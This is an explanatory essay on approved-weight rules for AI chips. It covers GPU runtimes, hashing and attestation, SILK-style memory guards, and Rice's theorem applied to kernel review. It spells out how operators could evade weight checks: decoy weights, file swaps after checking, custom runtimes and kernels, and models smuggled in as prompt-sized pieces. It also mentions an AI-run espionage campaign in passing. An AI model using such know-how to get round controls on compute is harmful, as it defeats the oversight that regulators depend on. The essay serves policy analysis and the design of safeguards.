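# Whether approving model weights limits what an AI chip can compute

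## Approved-weight rules and how an accelerator runs a model

An approved-weight rule is a proposed kind of AI regulation that would allow a chip to run an AI model only if an authority had approved the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a large language model has billions of them. Together with the code that uses them, they determine what the model does. The rule would apply to accelerators, which are chips designed for the large matrix calculations of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run any program written for them.

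Such a rule is appealing because few companies make advanced accelerators, while anyone can copy a weight file and nobody can recall it once it has spread. If chips blocked unapproved weights, stray copies would matter much less. But weights are data, and a programmable chip does to data whatever its code instructs, so a rule about weights may not restrict the computation itself. How serious this gap is depends on what happens inside a server when it runs a model.

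### From weight file to output

A GPU server has two kinds of processor, each with its own memory. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of the documentation for its GPU programming platform, CUDA, uses "host" for the ordinary processor (the CPU) and its memory, and "device" for the GPU and its memory. Programs always start on the host. Host code copies data into GPU memory and then starts small programs on the GPU, which NVIDIA calls kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). One kernel might multiply two matrices and another might add two lists of numbers. Often millions of threads run the same kernel in parallel.

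Two layers of software, the driver and the firmware, sit between the program and the chip. The driver runs on the host, and nothing can use the GPU without it. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* compares it to an operating system for the GPU. The firmware runs below the driver, on small processors inside the hardware. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a processor that handles start-up and management tasks, and according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, its firmware files come with the driver.

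The runtime sits above the driver and is the software that loads a model, feeds it inputs and sends kernels to the accelerator. (NVIDIA's "CUDA runtime" is narrower, a library for tasks such as copying data and launching kernels.) vLLM is an open-source runtime, and Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through its code.

At start-up, vLLM picks a GPU, checks that it has enough free memory, and builds the model's architecture (the layers and how they connect) before loading the weights. The weights are often stored in Safetensors, a format that PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a simple header followed by raw numerical data, with no executable content. Hugging Face designed it to replace an older format whose files could run arbitrary code when opened. The runtime reads the numbers from the file and copies them into GPU memory. vLLM then records the sequence of GPU work for later replay,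 unless the operator turns this feature off.

When a user sends a prompt, the runtime splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token to its number, and copies the numbers to the GPU. Kernels turn each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and pass the vectors through the layers. Modular's *How does LLM inference work* describes a typical layer as two operations: one mixes information across tokens, and the other transforms each token separately. After the last layer, the model produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The runtime picks a token according to its sampling settings, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. After the first pass, which covers the whole prompt, each pass processes only the newest token because the runtime has kept the intermediate results for the earlier ones. The loop stops at a length limit, a special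 end token, or a piece of text the user specified in advance.

Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying weights by inputs. Take a toy layer with the weights

W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]]

and the input x = (4, 5). A kernel that multiplies them gives (2·4 + 0·5, 1·4 + 3·5) = (8, 19). A kernel that adds up the entries of W gives 6. A kernel that ignores W and copies x gives (4, 5). The weights are the same in all three cases, and a check on W would pass each time.

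The kernels come with the runtime and its libraries, not with the weights. On NVIDIA's platform, a program can also load other kernels without involving the weight file. It can supply them in an intermediate language, PTX, which the driver compiles into machine code when the program loads them, or it can use an NVIDIA library to compile new kernels from source while it is running.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

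A weight check tests whether the weights being loaded into the chip are on an allowlist of approved weights, and refuses any that aren't. It usually relies on a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short value (256 bits for the common SHA-256). Changing one number in the file changes this value. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the file hasn't changed since.

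Model publishers already sign their models, as NVIDIA has done since March 2025 for those it publishes in its online catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file in the package, including configuration files as well as weights. People who download a model can choose to check the signature to guard against tampering by others. An approved-weight rule would use the same cryptography to restrict the operator, meaning whoever controls the machine and may want to run something unapproved on it. The operator must therefore have no way to skip the check, which is much harder to arrange.

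Hardware can hash software as well as weights. A hash of a piece of software or configuration is called a measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the standard approach, in which read-only code in the chip measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating-system kernel, and each later layer measures the next. In remote attestation, the machine sends these measurements, signed with a key in the hardware, to an outsider, who compares them with the values expected from approved software. Many such schemes rely on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Some NVIDIA GPUs now have one, but its reports may not cover all of the GPU's work.

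### The proposals

The idea of putting rules into chips is older than the idea of approving weights. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on every data-centre AI chip to enforce export controls and, later, international agreements. The module would not check model weights, but it would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence.

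Approved-weight rules are central to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* Under its proposal, "a GPU would refuse to load a model's tensors" (the arrays that hold the weights) without proof that the model met a safety standard. The post addresses the risks of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, and the post cites Anthropic's discovery of an AI-run espionage campaign through such monitoring. Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids this monitoring and can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

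The post bases its proposal on web certificates, which a browser checks before it trusts a site. It concedes that nobody knows how to certify a language model as safe, so it proposes checking integrity instead, allowing the version that the laboratory released and refusing altered ones. To spare researchers and hobbyists who modify models harmlessly, it would apply the rule only to dangerously capable models. But the chip would then need some way to determine that an unlisted file is not a dangerous model. The post suggests putting the check in NVIDIA's driver, reasoning that new GPUs need recent software, though a commenter would rather put it in the chip.

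andrekramermsc, a writer on Substack, published a scheme in 2026 with nearly the opposite motive. Under "Verified Open weights", chips would compute a checksum of the weights and would not run or train a model unless its developer had published them. The target is secret training. Training changes the weights over and over, so no fixed list of hashes could cover it. The scheme therefore asks developers to publish the successive changes too, and requires several parties, for example three, to verify continued training. Publication takes the place of a safety judgement, and the files that worry the LessWrong author are the ones this rule would let through.

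*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a more detailed design, intended to stop large-scale use of stolen or diverted chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential function, such as addition or data routing. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to a usage allowance, every operation lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

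This design meters the quantity of computation. Petrie suggests only in the closing discussion, as future work, that licences might "permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads". Petrie does not explain how a circuit that guards an adder could identify which model the numbers belong to, which is the hard part. Even the basic off-switch still needs research and has no working prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms.

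Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, asks most directly whether we can "design a chip that can only run inference for specific models". (Inference means using a trained model rather than training one.) The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international treaty to restrict advanced AI. Gloria Z wants to rule out the use of dangerous models or, possibly, any training at all. She considers chips with one model fixed in the metal, judges them too inflexible for the industry, and settles for making it impossible to run forbidden software *undetected*.

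Under that plan, a company declares that a particular server ran model M on input X at a particular time and produced output Y, with hashes standing in for the private data. Inspectors then need to know whether each declaration is true, whether the work it describes is allowed, and whether the company has declared all its work. Gloria Z shows why completeness matters with a rough calculation. AI computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single floating-point operations such as an addition or a multiplication. If a site has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 FLOPs a second, 1% of its capacity is 10^17 FLOPs a second. If the company hid that 1%, it could reach 10^24 FLOPs, a limit in the institute's draft treaty, in 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

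### Three rules that are easy to confuse

"Only approved models may run" can mean at least three things, depending on how much of the software stack the rule covers. The stack is everything that runs below and around a model: firmware, driver, operating system, runtime, kernels and settings.

| Rule | What needs approval | What the operator still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The weight file | The software stack and all inputs |
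| Weights and code | The weight file and the software stack | Inputs, in any form the runtime accepts |
| Weights, code and form of inputs | The weight file, the software stack, and limits on what an input may be | The content of inputs within those limits |

As described, the LessWrong post and Verified Open weights are weights-only rules. The common comparison in this debate is the iPhone, which CNAS and the commenter on the LessWrong post both mention, but an iPhone checks code. Apple's success in keeping unsigned apps off its phones is evidence that a company can enforce an allowlist of programs on hardware that other people possess, but not that an allowlist of data files would restrict what programs do.

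NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* describes a way to protect a model's owner from theft by tying the weights to approved code. The weights stay encrypted, and a server receives the key only after it has attested to its CPU, GPU, software image, launch configuration and firmware. An operator who doesn't want that model can still run something else on the same GPU without the key. A regulator needs the converse guarantee, that the chip will run nothing outside the approved combination.

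Gloria Z's plan is among the stricter rules. It has hardware attest to the exact software, which could send every input through safety filters. A separate rule should cover the form of inputs, because a runtime may accept more than text. Gordic notes that vLLM also takes token numbers and embeddings, the raw vectors that normally exist only inside the model. Someone who can supply raw vectors has far more control over the arithmetic than someone who types a question.

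### Who might resist

A hobbyist owns one or two gaming cards, fully controls the machine and has little money. CNAS would aim its mechanisms mainly at data-centre chips, with at most limited ones on consumer GPUs, whereas the LessWrong proposal would reach hobbyists directly because it puts its check in a driver update. Only one person needs to find a way round the check and post it for everyone else to download. However, the LessWrong commenter observes that nobody has published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone running recent software, despite the prestige it would bring.

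A company has engineers and many chips, but it also has customers, a legal department, and staff who might report evasion. Ansari expects commercial evaders to rely less on physical attacks than on altering firmware where start-up checks are weak, disguising workloads, and exploiting bugs in the licence code. To deter them, evasion only has to cost more than compliance. Petrie plans for a more capable evader, a clandestine project with a billion dollars and hardware experts. Ansari places such well-funded groups between companies and states, and thinks they could carry out selective physical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage during a check.

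A state can open chips and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is infeasible, so Ansari considers a back door inserted during design or manufacturing the greater danger. Gloria Z adds that a state may have leverage over the chip's maker, and that whoever holds the maker's keys can forge attestations without touching a chip. Ansari therefore asks only that tampering by states leave evidence inspectors can find, not that it be prevented.

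All of these attacks target the check. If the rule covers only weights, an operator of any kind may not need to attack the check, because writing a different program for a GPU is ordinary work.

### Questions for an assessor

The discussion below starts with the operator's easiest route, because there is little point in studying unusual ways to misuse an approved model if the operator can supply other code.

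1. Which altered or unapproved models does a weight check catch, and which get past it?
2. Who supplies the code that runs once the weights have passed, and what else can that code make the chip do?
3. If only approved code may run, can the operator use an approved model as an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions given to it as data? How many FLOPs does that waste?
4. What would an authority have to examine in order to approve the whole software stack, and how often would it have to start again?
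5. What can today's GPUs prove to an outsider about what they ran?
6. Would it work better to approve kinds of operation, or properties of programs, or to build chips that can do only one thing?
7. If unapproved work passes every check, does it still show in the chip's power use, timing or network traffic?

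## What a check on weights can detect

A weight check rejects any model that differs from the approved version, however slightly. A disk fault, sabotage and harmless extra training all lead to the same rejection, because a hash doesn't show how much the model's behaviour has changed. What else the check catches depends on which copy of the weights it examines. A server usually has one copy on disk, often another in the host's memory, and one in GPU memory, which the kernels read for every new token.

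### Checking the file

In the simplest design, the host hashes the weight file before loading it. Standard hash functions process a file in sequence, so a larger file takes longer. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives several minutes for a 100 GB model. That delay is acceptable for a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but too long for one that switches models all day.

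The file check detects a wrong or damaged file, but not changes made to the weights afterwards. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Li, Ma and Yan (2026) tested it in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* by running a small language model inside a trusted execution environment on a CPU and loading it in two ways. Both loaders hashed the weight file and compared the result with the approved value. The first then built the model from the hashed bytes still in memory, while the second reopened the file by its path. When the researchers swapped the file before the check, both loaders rejected it every time. Swapping it after the check changed all 180 outputs from the second loader and none of the 180 from the first.

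Closing this gap adds little loading time. The median was 6.2 seconds when the loader used the bytes it had already checked and 5.6 seconds when it reopened the file, and the uncertainty was wide enough that the true difference could be zero. Storing the files on a read-only disk image worked just as well. But both fixes depend on an approved loader, and an operator who controls the machine can install a different one.

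Some systems rely on a single check of the weights for a long time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes one that hashes the weights at start-up and reuses the result in its reports on every later output. Those reports identify the weights the system loaded, but whether the weights in memory are still the same many requests later depends on how well the trusted execution environment has protected them.

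### Checking the copy in GPU memory

Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU can detect changes made on the way there, which a check on the host would miss. It also suits servers that move data directly from storage to the GPU, because a check on the CPU would require routing the weights through it first.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes model weights on a GPU using a Merkle tree, a way of hashing data in pieces. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block in a separate GPU thread. Other threads then hash neighbouring results together in pairs, halving the number of hashes each round until one remains. The GPU can process thousands of blocks at once because no block has to wait for another.

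PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so the researchers compared three ways of hashing them. They copied all the layers into one continuous block, hashed each layer separately, or left the layers in place and gave each thread an address from a lookup table. The in-place version was usually fastest. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, it was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function, with the largest speedup for GPT2-XL with SHA3. With SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, the largest speedup on that card was about 30 times. For GPT2-XL, the in-place version needed 54 MB of extra memory, whereas copying the layers took 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself.

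GPT2-XL was the largest model in those tests. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs say their own GPU method cuts the time for 100 GB from minutes to seconds, but their paper's "Performance Results" section contains no measurements. The claim is still plausible, since a thirtyfold speed-up would turn five minutes into ten seconds. Speed probably won't stop anyone from building a weight check.

A bigger problem is who controls the check. Sentry protects users from tampered downloads, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user runs it honestly. Software on the host gives the GPU a list of layers and their addresses, and the hashing kernel reads whatever is at those addresses. A dishonest operator could point it at an untouched copy of an approved model while other kernels compute with different numbers elsewhere in memory. The operator would need to keep that copy in memory only until the check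 finished.

Spoczynski and Melara want to back the check with hardware, but they list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as features for future Intel equipment. Their sample code also shows how easy it is to reintroduce the timing gap. It reads the weight file, hashes the contents on the GPU, and then loads the model by opening the file again from its path, as the vulnerable loader did in Li and colleagues' test.

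*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a separate processor between the AI chip and the rest of the world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, with access to all data and instructions going in and out. This processor, rather than the operator, would run the check, so the operator would find it much harder to skip. The processor's designers would still have to specify what it should hash and how it should recognise a model in the traffic.

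### What the hash has to cover

A model file has a fixed order of bytes, but in GPU memory the layers are scattered and may be in a different format, and a large model is split across several GPUs. Gloria Z warns that if the hash is loosely specified, two very different models can have the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

Suppose a scheme hashes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 but not their layout, perhaps to keep the model's architecture secret. Filling a matrix row by row gives [[1, 2], [3, 4]], and filling it column by column gives [[1, 3], [2, 4]]. Both matrices have the same hash, but for the input (1, 0), the first gives (1, 3) and the second gives (1, 2). Sentry's simplest method joins the values of all the layers and hashes them without the layers' names or shapes. That is adequate when honest software supplies the rest, but under a rule aimed at operators, the hash would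 have to cover the names and shapes too.

*VRMaaS* (2026) describes a scheme for proving that a particular model produced a score. The scheme gives each group of weights an identifier, which is a hash of the model's name, the layer, the weights' role in that layer, their shape, and their "view" (how to read the stored numbers). It also requires proof that the computation used the authenticated values.

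Checking too early causes a similar problem. Operators often save memory by quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. A 4-bit format might store each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, along with a scale that many weights share. If the check happens before quantization, the operator can convert the weights however they like. If it happens afterwards but omits the scale, a stored 3 could mean 0.3 or 30.

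Li and colleagues tested one such setting, the scale that determines how strongly an adapter applies. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task. At the normal scale, all 144 outputs differed from those of the unadapted model, but at a scale of zero, all 144 matched. The same adapter was in memory in both cases and would have passed the same hash check.

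An authority has to approve weights in the form the chip will use, with a separate entry for each quantized version. It also has to handle models split across GPUs, since each chip holds only a slice of the weights and the slices depend on how many chips share the work. A Merkle tree helps because it lets a chip verify one block against the hash of the whole model without holding the rest.

### Checking while the model runs

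Even a well-specified check at loading time doesn't stop the operator from swapping the weights afterwards. One answer is to repeat the check at random times, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes for monitoring large training runs. The chip's firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the weights in its memory and store their hash for inspectors. The times must be unpredictable because, with a fixed schedule, the operator could put innocuous weights in place just before each snapshot.

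The paper's examples assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, a chip that ran unapproved weights for 30 days would have a 95% chance of recording them. If it ran them for only one day, the chance would be about 10%. One snapshot every ten days may be enough to catch training, which occupies many chips for weeks, but someone who only wants to use an unapproved model may need just an hour. To catch an hour's use with 90% probability, the chip would need to take a snapshot about every 26 minutes on average. If each snapshot took ten seconds, they would take up about 0.6% of the chip's time, which is acceptable. However, snapshots only record a violation and do not prevent it.

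A stricter design verifies the weights every time the chip reads them from memory. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides small cryptographic checks in the lowest bits of quantized weights. A guard circuit between the memory and the processor tests these checks as the data arrive, and holds back results until a longer check on the whole segment has passed. In simulations with a model of half a billion weights, the guard made reading the weights take 0.41% longer, and the extra data came to 0.2% of the weights' size. The checks raised the models' perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, by less than 0.4%.

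The guard and its buffers came to a quarter of the area of the small accelerator that the researchers simulated. In that test, the guard handled only 4 bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 GB a second at the circuit's 600 MHz. Memory on a high-end GPU can deliver about a thousand times as much, so a data-centre version would need many guards in parallel.

SILK would catch an operator who altered approved weights in memory between one token and the next. But a running model also stores intermediate results in the same memory, and nobody can approve those in advance because they depend on the prompt. The guard adds checks to these results when the chip writes them and tests the checks when the chip reads them back. Passing the test shows that nobody has changed the numbers since the chip wrote them, but not what they are for. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*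 (2026) proposes a similar check for stored results in vLLM, which vLLM doesn't normally check. The system would hash each block again whenever a request reuses it, and recompute the block if the hash had changed.

### Nothing marks a number as a weight

The chip cannot restrict its checks to "the weights" because it has no way to tell which numbers those are. Take the toy weights from the previous section, W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]], and a second block of numbers, V = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. Their product is

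WV = [[2, 4], [1, 5]].

Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices: W, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and V, with columns (1, 0) and (2, 1). If W is an approved layer, the columns of V are two inputs, and the outputs are the columns of the product, (2, 1) and (4, 5). If V is the layer, the rows of W are the inputs, and the outputs are the rows of the product, (2, 4) and (1, 5). (Many programs write inputs as rows and put the weights on the right.) In both cases the chip performs the same eight multiplications and four additions and stores the same four numbers. The cases differ only in which matrix the programmer calls the model and which the data.

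Requiring every multiplication to include at least one approved block would stop approved models from working. In attention, the step that mixes information across tokens, a language model multiplies vectors computed from the newest token by vectors computed from earlier ones, and neither set is in the weight file. The hardware therefore has to allow products of two unapproved blocks. An operator who can write kernels can multiply an unapproved model's weights by private data in the same way, and the hardware can't tell the difference.

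The firmware can't identify weights by their location alone either, because different programs keep them in different parts of memory, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* acknowledges. The paper suggests having the operator declare the location and hand over the compiled code for later analysis, or having a trusted server verify and sign the code before the chip runs it. Both solutions depend on checking code. The paper also finds no straightforward way to distinguish neural-network training from other heavy computation run on the same chips, such as climate modelling.

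The direction of the traffic also does not reveal what the data are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns against assuming that training data flow into a cluster of chips and finished weights flow out, since a cluster can generate its own training data and chips also exchange weights throughout training.

### A limit on unapproved data

A check that ignores small blocks of data and refuses any large block not on the allowlist would also refuse data from approved models, because a running model produces huge amounts of unapproved data itself. The rule relies on prompts being short and capable models being big, but it doesn't account for this data.

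Most of it is in the key-value cache, where the runtime keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens. For every token, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, in each of several parallel units called key-value heads. Consider a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, dimensions typical of a model with about 70 billion weights. If each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, one token needs

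2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

A context of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, therefore needs 131,072 × 327,680 bytes, or about 43 GB, per user. A model with 21 billion 16-bit weights is about the same size, so any limit that lets the approved model handle its longest documents also leaves room for an unapproved model of that size. Four users with full contexts would need 172 GB, more than the 140 GB that the approved model's weights occupy.

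Applying the limit to individual blocks works no better because, in this example, the keys for a single layer take up 268 MB, while a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns takes up 134 MB.

Small blocks can matter too. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of the kind Li and colleagues used would need only 131,072 numbers to modify it, or 0.8% as many. Their adapter taught a model to extract hotel and restaurant bookings from conversations. With the adapter, the model got 62% of the test conversations entirely right on a GPU, compared with 14% when it was given three worked examples in the prompt instead. An adapter that removed a model's safeguards could be just as small, and would fit within any size limit that left room for ordinary prompts.

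A better rule would depend on where the data came from. The 131,072 tokens that fill a 43 GB cache take up only about half a megabyte when they arrive as 4-byte token numbers. A chip could therefore accept only small amounts of unapproved data from outside and place no limit on data it had written itself. SILK's guard already makes roughly this distinction. Servers sometimes move a cache to the host's memory and back, but the chip could sign the data on the way out and verify the signature when the data returns.

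This rule, which is based on where data came from, would stop someone from loading an unapproved model in one go, but it is only as effective as the control over the code the chip runs. Someone could instead send the model in pieces disguised as prompts, which at 1 MB a second would deliver 43 GB in 12 hours. A kernel that copies each piece into a spare area of memory would turn it into data that the chip has written. An approved runtime would contain no such kernel. Training is an even harder case, because a model trained from scratch starts from random numbers and the chip itself writes every weight that follows.

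### When the software is honest

A check on weights catches many problems if the operator runs the intended software and wants the check to work. It stops a corrupted download from being loaded, and it stops an engineer from loading last month's experimental version instead of the approved one. It also protects the operator from sabotage by other people. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry partly for this purpose, and they cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who sabotaged the firm's internal models. A company that intends to obey an approved-weight rule would get inexpensive protection against its own mistakes and a record of what it had loaded.

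The check would also stop some people who don't intend to comply but make little effort to get round it. A hobbyist who downloads a model without safeguards and opens it in standard software would get an error message. To run the model, they would have to find or write a runtime that skips the check or gives it decoy weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a trusted execution environment hash the weights together with the code that runs them, so that inspectors could confirm that a company had deployed the same combination it had tested. The report estimates that this is one to four years away, and leaves open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or new ones would be needed.

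## Unapproved code on a chip that checks weights

Under a weights-only rule, the operator still decides what code the chip runs. How much that matters depends on how code gets onto a GPU, who can put it there, and whether an authority could realistically review it.

### How code reaches the GPU

Programmers usually write kernels in C++ or Python. One compiler turns the source code into PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate language, and another turns the PTX into machine instructions for a particular generation of GPU. For a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, the main line of source might be c[i] = a[i] + b[i]. In PTX, that line becomes two instructions that load numbers from memory, one that adds them and one that stores the result, plus some arithmetic to compute the addresses.

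The driver often compiles PTX into machine code while the program is running. NVIDIA explains that a program can contain machine code, PTX or both, so old software can run on new GPUs once the driver has compiled its PTX for the new chip. NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* describes functions that accept PTX as a string of text and return machine code for the program to load. A program can therefore write a new kernel, compile it and run it without saving it to disk. LLVM's *User Guide for NVPTX Back-end* documents an open-source alternative to NVIDIA's compiler.

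*The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) describes how a program then starts a kernel. The program gives the driver the kernel's name and gets back a handle, which it can use any number of times. A running kernel can also start other kernels without going back to the CPU. A check on the request by name would reveal only a name that the programmer chose, and would miss any kernels that start on the GPU. A check on each compiled file as the driver loads it would cover kernels started either way, because kernels that start one another are in the same file.

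On an ordinary server, any program with permission to use the GPU can do all of this without administrator rights or a signature from NVIDIA. A runtime like vLLM has no special status, and a student's first kernel reaches the chip in the same way. NVIDIA encourages people to write their own kernels. *CUTLASS 4.6.0* (2026), the documentation for its library of matrix-multiplication code, recommends that students, researchers and performance engineers use a new Python interface for writing them.

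### Where the check runs

If the weight check is part of a runtime, it applies only to models loaded with that runtime. But a runtime is an ordinary program, and many are open source. Version 0.26.0 of vLLM, one of these, contained changes from 212 contributors. An operator can avoid the check by editing their own copy of the runtime, switching to one without it, or writing their own.

Custom runtimes are also normal in honest companies, so an authority couldn't treat an unfamiliar one as a sign of evasion. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what Alibaba's production servers were running and found kernels from four serving frameworks.

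The driver is harder to avoid because nothing can use the GPU without it. But the driver receives a model as blocks of bytes to copy and kernels to run, with no file name or publisher attached, so it would depend on the runtime to identify which bytes were weights. The driver also runs on the host, which the operator administers. The LessWrong proposal relies on new GPUs needing recent drivers, which prevents operators from using an old driver but not from altering a new one. Preventing that would require a check on the driver by something outside the operator's control.

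In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare the stronger places to put a check, one of which is firmware. A chip with Secure Boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and one with rollback protection also refuses older versions. They cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which form a management unit with access to everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. Firmware on that unit could inspect the chip's memory whether or not the operator wanted it to. However, only the manufacturer can add such a check, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

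The other strong position is the separate guard processor from the previous section, which shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. Its designers could publish the whole design for inspection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guards would replace the older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work.

Adding a guard to existing machines would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne favour a version that replaces the network card, which carries traffic between servers. But kernels usually come from the CPU in the same server, so a guard in the network card would have to look for them by reading the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory.

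| Where the check runs | Who can change it | What it has access to |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The operator | Models loaded with that runtime |
| Driver | The operator, unless something else verifies the driver | Blocks of data and kernels, with no reliable labels |
| Signed firmware | The chip's manufacturer | Potentially everything on the GPU |
| Guard processor | Whoever signs its updates | Everything that enters the enclosure |

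Each step down the table makes the check harder to remove, but none helps much if the check still covers only weights. Firmware can confirm that an approved model is in memory, but the kernels may be using other numbers. Both firmware and a guard could refuse to run unapproved *kernels*, which would be far more effective but would require the authority to approve code.

Petrie and Aarne point out that trusted execution environments can make a record of approved software hard to fake, but don't stop a developer from running different software without such a record.

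### Can a program decide which kernels are safe?

If the authority has to approve code, it would benefit from a program that reads each kernel and decides whether to allow it. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what such programs can do.

*Let P be a property that some computable functions have and others lack. No procedure can take any program whatever and always decide correctly whether the function that program computes has property P.*

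"Function" here means the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, including the inputs on which the program never finishes. The theorem therefore applies to what a program computes, not to its code.

Suppose the authority wants to know whether a kernel trains a model. To apply the theorem, we have to define training in terms of inputs and outputs. Let's say a program trains a model if, for at least one input of weights and data, it returns weights that fit the data better. Some programs do this, and a program that returns its input unchanged does not, so the theorem applies.

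The proof is short. Take any program Q, and build a program K that does two things:

1. Run Q and throw away the result.
2. Perform one training step on the weights and data, and return the new weights.

If Q eventually finishes, K trains. If Q runs forever, K never returns anything, so it doesn't train. A perfect detector of training would therefore also detect whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

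The theorem limits regulators less than it may seem to. It assumes unlimited memory, but a GPU has a fixed amount, so in principle one could check a program by following the GPU through all its possible states. This is impractical because a GPU with 80 GB of memory has 2^640,000,000,000 of them. More helpfully, the theorem rules out only a detector that is right about *every* program. It allows a detector that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and an authority can refuse every program in the last group. An allowlist is the crudest version of this approach, since it refuses whatever nobody has reviewed.

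The authority could also make people write kernels in a restricted language. If every loop has a limit fixed in advance, for example, every program finishes, so K's trick with Q no longer works. Many matrix kernels already limit their loops this way. Or the authority could check which operations the chip performed, instead of predicting what a program might do.

Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem only briefly, and say it is "unclear how relevant these limits are" to accelerator workloads. They add that the problem disappears if developers declare each operation as the chip performs it, because the checker then has to verify only what happened. I think that's about right, though it may slightly overstate the theorem's importance. An authority can require whoever submits a kernel to prove that it's acceptable, as regulators do with drugs and aircraft, so it doesn't need a way to judge every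 possible program.

There is a more practical difficulty, which is that training usually isn't a property of any one kernel. Take the toy layer again, with weights W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]] and input x = (4, 5), which gives (8, 19). Suppose the correct answer is (7, 20). The error is then (1, −1). To find out how to change the weights, multiply the error, as a column, by the input, as a row:

[[4, 5], [−4, −5]].

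Subtracting one hundredth of this from W gives [[1.96, −0.05], [1.04, 3.05]]. The new weights produce (7.59, 19.41), which reduces both errors from 1 to 0.59. This complete training step took a matrix multiplication, a scaling and some subtractions. Kernels for all of these also have legitimate uses in running a model, so an inspector who checked each kernel separately would correctly conclude that it doesn't train a model. The sequence was a training step because of the order in which the host program started the kernels and the data it gave them.

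In practice, training software tends to use different kernels from inference software. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared which kernels several jobs used from PyTorch's main GPU library. For a small image model, 42% of the kernels used in training or inference were used in both. For a translation model, 24% were. The overlap between inference with the image model and inference with the translation model was even lower, at 13%. An unfamiliar set of kernels is therefore more likely to indicate a new model than a training run.

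### How many kernels there are

An authority could list the approved kernels and refuse the rest, instead of analysing kernels. The list's length depends on what counts as one kernel, because a single matrix multiplication can have many compiled versions. These differ in number format, how they cut the matrices into tiles, and how groups of threads share the work. Which version is fastest depends on the size of the matrices and the chip.

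NVIDIA's CUTLASS library normally builds one tile size for each combination of number format, instruction type and memory layout. Building all its standard matrix-multiplication and convolution kernels produces "tens of thousands", according to NVIDIA's documentation from June 2026. Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, have a more exhaustive setting. NVIDIA's *CUTLASS Profiler* puts the number of possible combinations at that setting "in the order of millions of kernels" and warns that just generating and filtering them can take hours. NVIDIA hasn't tested them all, and some won't compile or start.

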